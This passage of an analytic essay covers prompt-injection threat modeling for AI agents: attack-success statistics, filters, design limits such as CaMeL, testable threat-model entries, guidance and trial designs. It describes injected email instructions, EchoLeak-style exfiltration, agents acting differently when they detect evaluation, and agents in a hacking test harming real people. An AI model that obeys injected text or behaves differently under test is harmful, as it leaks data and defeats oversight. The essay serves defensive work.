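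The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same scenario usually aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan test had a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Evidently some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so further attempts added little after the first few dozen.

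Statisticians estimate the loss of information like this:

effective attempts = total attempts / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ is how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The Shade coding test makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. If ρ were 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would give about as much information as 383 independent attempts. Adding scenarios would make the estimate far more precise than adding attempts per scenario would.

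Testing the same scenarios with and without the filter recovers some of the lost precision. Some scenarios are harder than others whether or not the filter is on, and comparing the two results for each scenario removes much of that variation.

A percentage doesn't show how few scenarios were tested. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 at computer use are 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. These match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's September test of computer use had 14 scenarios, so the figures probably come from those scenarios. A difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance.

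Even when no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be above zero. Fable 5.1, with its strongest safeguards on, resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios. By a standard rule of thumb, zero successes in n independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so attacks could still work in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios. OpenAI similarly notes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

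### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training a model to resist prompt injection and filtering what it reads both make attacks less likely to work, but they may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. The probes cut the newer Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, yet the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

The alternative is to design the agent so that a successful deception can do little damage. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text should not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They describe six ways to do this. In one, the agent commits to a list of actions before reading anything from outside. In another, a model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a second model that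 never sees the text uses the tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this idea further with a system called CaMeL. Suppose the mug shop's clerk asks the agent to refund the order mentioned in a customer's latest email. A trusted model, which does not see the email, turns the request into a short program that finds the email, extracts the order number, and refunds that order. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an order number. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the shop's rules before each action.

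A hidden instruction to refund the last ten orders now has no effect, because the program refunds only one. The email could still cause the second model to return the wrong order number, so the shop also needs a rule that the order must belong to the sender.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%, so the defense reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, because an agent can't plan every step in advance if the user asks it to follow the instructions in an email.

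A "provable" guarantee covers only the rules someone has written, so a missing rule leaves a gap. It also covers actions more than answers, so the agent could still give the clerk an attacker's bank details, as the email assistant could.

For actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds, these limits still seem clearly better than a filter alone, because they don't depend on the attacker failing to find the right words. They are also easier to test. The shop can replace the model with a script that requests the most harmful actions testers can think of, then check that the code refuses them. If a refund cap fails even once, it has a bug that a programmer can fix, so finding the problem doesn't take 1,443 attempts. The shop can also combine the limits with trained resistance and filters, which remain useful for harmful answers that the code can't catch.

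### Mitigations and threat modeling

All of these tests measure whether a mitigation works, which is *e* in the earlier formula. They don't show whether threat modeling led anyone to choose it. The probes would have reduced Opus 5's attack success rate by the same amount whether Anthropic's engineers thought of them during threat modeling, read about them or added them after an incident. To credit threat modeling, we would also need to know what the developers would have done without it.

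The tests also cover only the threats that somebody thought to include. Attack success rates don't cover harm without an attacker, so an agent with a rate of zero could still have broken into the Medicare portal. The tests can also leave out routes that an attacker could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the document, but was more likely than earlier models to follow one kind of malicious instruction. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the weak point is text that users paste in themselves. If the mug shop's clerk copies customers' emails into the chat, a good score on web pages and tools could be misleading, and the shop would have to notice that route before it could test it.

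## What would make an agent threat model more than compliance

Teams need a threat model to decide what to test and tests to find out whether their mitigations work, but many have only one of the two. The Dutch organizations held threat modeling sessions but often didn't act on the results, while AI developers publish attack success rates but rarely the list of threats they considered. To connect the two, teams need to give each entry in a threat model an owner, a design decision, a test, a measurement of the remaining risk and a trigger for review.

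### What each entry needs

The owner of a threat should be one named person who can get the product changed or accept the risk. If a threat belongs to "the security team", work on it can stall because everyone assumes someone else is handling it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, also recommends that organizations define who owns the risks of their agents.

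The owner then records a design decision, and accepting the risk has to be a legitimate option. Because every open threat delayed the release, the mug shop's team stopped listing threats it couldn't fix. If the owner can sign to accept a threat instead, the team has less reason to hide it, and anyone can later see who accepted which threats.

A test is useful only if the mitigation could fail it, so the team should decide beforehand what would count as a failure. The six agencies recommend using threat models to define the scenarios for evaluating an agent. The team should also check the assumptions a mitigation depends on, such as whether a test machine is cut off from the internet.

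Few mitigations for agents remove a threat completely, so each threat model entry needs a measurement of the remaining risk. The obvious choice is the attack success rate, recorded with the test date, the number of attempts and a description of the attacker. The owner also needs to know how much damage one successful attack could do.

The agencies give an example of why reviews need triggers. A fictional company gives its purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. A threat model written at deployment could have been accurate then but badly out of date by the time of the attack.

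The agencies advise evaluating agents under changes in models, tools and access, so a change in any of these is a sensible trigger for reviewing the threat model. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) lists other triggers that apply to any software, including a prominent incident at another company, after which a team should ask whether the same attack would work on its own product.

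After an incident of its own, an organization should do more than add an entry to its threat model. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the British institute responded when agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests in real time and reconsidering how it designed them.

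A team can automate some of the triggers. Its release software can compare the agent's current model, tools and permissions with those in the entry, and block the release if they differ and nobody has repeated the test. This won't catch a change that the model's supplier makes without notice, so the team should also rerun a small set of attacks every week or so.

### One threat, two entries

The table below shows a compliance-style entry and a testable entry for the same threat to the email assistant. All the details are fictional.

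| | Compliance-style entry | Testable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Prompt injection | A malicious email makes the assistant send a company file to an outsider |
| Owner | Security team | The assistant's product manager, by name |
| Decision | Input filter in place; staff trained | Ordinary code holds any message that would take a file outside the company until the user approves it. The notice shows the real file and recipient. Each approval covers one file. |
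| Test | Annual security review | A script replaces the model and requests 200 forbidden messages. Outside testers then attack the assistant in 300 different scenarios, with volunteers playing the user. The change fails if the code sends any forbidden message or if more than 5% of attacks succeed. |
| Remaining risk | Low | The code held all 200 messages. Attacks succeeded in 6 of 300 scenarios (2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%), down from 60. Task success fell from 85% to 83%. |
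| Next review | In 12 months | When the model, tools or file access change; after a successful attack on a similar product; in 12 months at the latest |

An auditor could accept the compliance-style entry because nothing in it is clearly false. But the team could have written the same words about an assistant that leaked files every day. "Low" isn't based on a measurement, and the filter could be stopping most attacks or hardly any.

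The testable entry shows that the remaining weakness is human approval. The code worked as intended, and all six leaks happened because a volunteer approved the message. The leak rate in real use could be higher, since a volunteer in a test may be more alert than an employee at the end of the day.

Even 2% may be too much. If attackers sent the company a thousand such emails a year, it could lose about 20 files. The owner might accept that loss for ordinary documents but prevent the assistant from sending confidential ones outside the company.

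This entry covers only messages the assistant sends. A leak through the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak, would bypass the approval step, so it needs a separate entry and test. The confidential price list also needs its own entry and test. Because that case involves no attacker, testers would have to look for it with ordinary requests, including some the assistant can't fulfill.

### What current guidance asks for

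Most guidance on securing agents is voluntary. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA added *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The table separates what organizations should write down from what they should test.

| Source | Status | In writing | By testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Voluntary | A threat model based on current lists of threats; policies on who owns risks | Scenarios based on threat models; regular red teaming; attempts to get around safeguards |
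| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Voluntary | Severity criteria for incidents; a policy for responding to them | Tests of controls before deployment; drills |
| OWASP's top 10 for agents | Voluntary | A list of threats to start from | Nothing required |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law | A risk assessment in the product's technical documentation | Regular security tests |

The government guidance goes beyond paperwork. Under the May guidance, organizations should use test results to check their existing controls and develop stronger ones. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that an agent's autonomy should increase only as confidence in the agent grows.

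But the May guidance doesn't set a level of security that agents must reach. According to the guidance, current tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible." That is a good reason not to set a pass mark yet, but without one, a company could run every recommended test, get poor results and deploy its agent anyway. The FDA is stricter with medical devices, since it asks for test evidence that the countermeasures work.

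The May guidance does set one firm limit, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An email assistant that searches confidential files would exceed that limit, and many agents already in use probably would too.

NIST is still working on more detailed guidance. In November, it released a draft (NIST, 2026) that classifies attacks on agents and their mitigations, with comments due by December 18. This should help people use the same terms for the same attacks, but agreeing on terms doesn't require anyone to run tests.

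NIST is also adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI in a series of "overlays" for different uses. In early December, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed agents among the proposed uses. (Under a September executive order, US agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".) The volume on agents is the last of five in the release plan, and NIST (2026) expected to finish the series in 2027.

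NIST concluded from early experiments with prompt injection that evaluations need to be adaptive. It asked for further ideas in a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), partly to develop ways of measuring agents' security.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act isn't specific to agents. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider it "tantamount" to requiring public threat models from late 2027, because manufacturers must include a risk assessment in their technical documentation. This seems overstated, since manufacturers must keep that documentation available for regulators but don't have to publish it. They only have to give users a narrower set of information, including foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks.

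### Publishing threat models

Loren Kohnfelder, who cowrote Microsoft's 1999 memo, and Adam Shostack want companies to publish their threat models even where no law requires it. Customers who ask whether a product is secure usually get a vague assurance. With the threat model, they can see which threats the designers considered and add defenses against any others that matter to them.

Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of a hospital choosing an infusion pump. One pump sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud, while another lets the hospital decide where to store them. A diagram in a public threat model could show this difference before the hospital buys a pump. Makers of medical devices already give threat models to US regulators, so publishing them would take little extra work.

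Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the usual objection that a public threat model is a "roadmap for attackers." They argue that it describes how a company has secured its product, not how to break it. If publishing it would help attackers, the product probably has a real vulnerability, which the company should fix rather than hide. Companies can also remove sensitive details before publishing. Secrecy doesn't stop determined attackers anyway, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz showed.

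This reply is convincing for flaws that a company can fix, but the email assistant's owner may have no way to eliminate the last 2% before publishing. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the threat, the decision, the success rate and the kind of test, but not the wording of the successful attacks. Customers would learn a lot from this summary, and it would add little to what attackers can learn by practicing on the agent itself.

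A company that expects customers and competitors to read its threat model also has a reason to leave out the threats it hasn't dealt with. Kohnfelder and Shostack respond that obvious omissions may make customers suspicious, and they want companies to include even fully mitigated threats and explain the mitigations. But customers can notice an omission only if they know enough to look for it. The evidence for public threat models is mostly examples and the two writers' experience, and Shostack runs a threat modeling business. They do call for research on the effects and costs.

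Agent developers don't seem to publish complete threat models yet. Kohnfelder and Shostack list a dozen published threat models, including those for Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and the download tool cURL. Their list isn't a formal survey, but it includes none for an agent product. The closest is Meta's threat model for Private Processing, a confidential environment for AI features in WhatsApp. Anthropic's system cards give success rates for several kinds of attack, which is part of what an agent threat model would need. A customer would also want to know which threats the developer considered and decided to accept.

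### The missing trial

Even a perfect set of entries can't show whether threat modeling prevents more flaws than the same effort spent on something else, but a randomized trial could.

Researchers would recruit teams about to build similar products and randomly assign half to threat modeling. The other half would spend the same number of hours on other security work, such as code review or training. If they did nothing extra, threat modeling could look effective merely because it reminded people to think about security, as a single sentence did in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

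Every team would then build and test its product as usual. Just before release, outside testers would attack each product for the same number of hours with the same tools, without knowing which group the team belonged to. Testing this late excludes flaws that the team's own process would have caught. The researchers would keep each team in its original group even if it skipped the threat modeling. Otherwise they would be comparing the most diligent teams in one group with all the teams in the other.

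Suppose the testers find an average of 10 flaws per product in the comparison group and 8 in the threat modeling group. Teams vary a lot in skill and in what they build, so their counts will vary more than chance alone would produce. Statisticians often use a negative binomial distribution for such counts, in which:

variance = μ + k × μ²

Here μ is the mean, and k, the dispersion, measures how much teams differ beyond chance. If k is 0.5 and the mean is 10, the variance is 60 and the standard deviation is about 7.7, so a product with 3 flaws and one with 17 would both be unremarkable. The number of teams needed in each group is approximately:

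n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + 2k) / [ln(μ₁/μ₂)]²

With the same significance level and power as in the calculation for the mug shop's filter, the result is:

n = 7.84 × (0.1 + 0.125 + 1) / 0.0498 ≈ 193

The trial would therefore need about 386 teams. The dispersion of 0.5 is an assumption, so it is worth checking how the answer changes with different inputs:

| Scenario | Mean flaws per product | Dispersion | Teams per group |
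|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 10 and 8 | 0.5 | 193 |
| Teams are more alike | 10 and 8 | 0.2 | 99 |
| Teams differ only by chance | 10 and 8 | 0 | 36 |
| Testers find half as many flaws | 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 229 |
| Threat modeling prevents 10% | 10 and 9 | 0.5 | 856 |
| Threat modeling prevents 50% | 10 and 5 | 0.5 | 22 |

Differences between teams account for most of the 193, so reducing those differences would help much more than hiring better testers. The researchers could have every team build the same product, as in the classroom study by Fulton and colleagues, or adjust for the number of flaws in each team's earlier work. A 20% reduction may be optimistic, and detecting a 10% reduction would take over 1,700 teams.

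At one week per product, the original trial would need 386 weeks of testing, or about eight years of one person's work. That is expensive but not unreasonable for a practice that regulators already require, and AI tools could now do much of the searching for vulnerabilities.

The same design would work for agents, with attack success and task success as the outcomes. Running more attacks can't make up for having too few teams, because a thousand attacks on one team's agent would measure that agent precisely but provide only one observation about threat modeling. Nobody seems to know how much agents from different teams vary, so researchers would need a pilot study before they could calculate how many teams to include.

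### Cheaper studies

A company that plans to introduce threat modeling could have its teams start in random order. Suppose it has 40 teams and 10 of them start each quarter. In the second quarter, 20 teams are doing threat modeling and 20 aren't, and testers can compare the new code from both groups. Better bug-finding tools affect both groups equally, so they don't distort this comparison the way they distort before-and-after counts. Managers may also accept this more readily than a trial in which half of the teams never get the training.

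The main weakness is the small sample. With 20 teams in each group, one quarter of data would be enough to reliably detect only effects of about 50% or larger, although combining several quarters would help. Developers also talk to one another, so teams still waiting may pick up some of the method early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

It would be cheaper still to compare the results of a penetration test with the earlier threat model, as one of the Dutch practitioners suggested. Suppose testers find 20 flaws in the email assistant, and someone outside the team sorts them:

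| What went wrong | Flaws | Share in the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have seen the flaw in the design | 7 | a |
| The flaw was visible, but the team didn't list the threat | 6 | r |
| The team listed the threat but didn't act on it | 5 | f |
| The team acted, but its change didn't work | 2 | e |

This team should improve its list and its follow-up before the quality of its fixes. The comparison takes perhaps a day, and any company that already pays for penetration tests can do it. A listed threat should count only if the entry named the specific part of the system and the harm, since "misaligned behavior" would match almost anything. But the comparison can't show how many flaws threat modeling prevented, because testers can find only the flaws that remain.

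Researchers could also run the trial on AI coding agents. Hundreds of agents could each build the same email assistant, half after writing a threat model and half after a different kind of security review of the same length. That would make a large sample affordable and probably reduce the variation between participants. The result would apply to software that AI writes, but it wouldn't show whether human developers learn from threat modeling or whether managers give them time to act on it.

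### Cost, gaming and harms that tests miss

The testable entry takes far more work than the compliance-style one. OWASP's longer guide lists 14 threats that apply to the email assistant. If each complete entry took three days, the first version of the threat model would take 42 working days, and every new model would require repeating some of the tests. Large companies can manage this work more easily than small ones. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) makes a similar point about compliance costs, which it says burden smaller firms more, in its review of comments sent to NIST on securing agents.

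A small team could write complete entries only for threats that could cause serious harm that is hard to undo, and accept each of the others in one line. A single script that requests forbidden actions can test the limits for several threats at once. If the agent's supplier published its threat model, each customer would only have to test what it had changed, such as the files it connected to the agent.

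Teams have a reason to game any number that managers reward. A team that has to keep the attack success rate below 5% could choose weak attacks, repeat the easiest scenarios or raise the limit after seeing the results. Fixing the limit in advance and letting outside testers choose the attacks would prevent the simplest tricks. Managers could also track how many of the testers' findings were missing from the threat model, which would discourage teams from listing too few threats. These measures work poorly if the team hires the testers and can replace them when it dislikes the results.

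With agents, a test result can be misleading even if everyone is honest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. An agent that recognizes a test could be more careful than usual or, like the Claude models that thought they were in a simulation, more reckless. Limits in ordinary code are less exposed to this because they don't depend on what the model believes.

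Some harms are very hard to test for. The email assistant might gradually lead employees to stop checking its answers, or its messages might interact badly with another company's agent. For such threats, the team should write "not measured" under remaining risk instead of "low," and say what limits the damage. If the assistant might give an attacker's bank details in an answer, for example, the finance department could call each supplier on a known number before changing its account details. That check protects the company even if nobody knows how often the assistant is wrong.

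For harms that come from interactions, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The team lists the system's important actions rather than possible attacks, and asks when each action would be dangerous to take, to omit, to take at the wrong time or to stop too soon. For "send a message," the dangerous cases include sending the confidential price list, even with no attacker involved, and failing to forward an urgent warning. The team still has to think of the circumstances and may not be able to test them all, but it can make someone responsible for each one and limit the damage.
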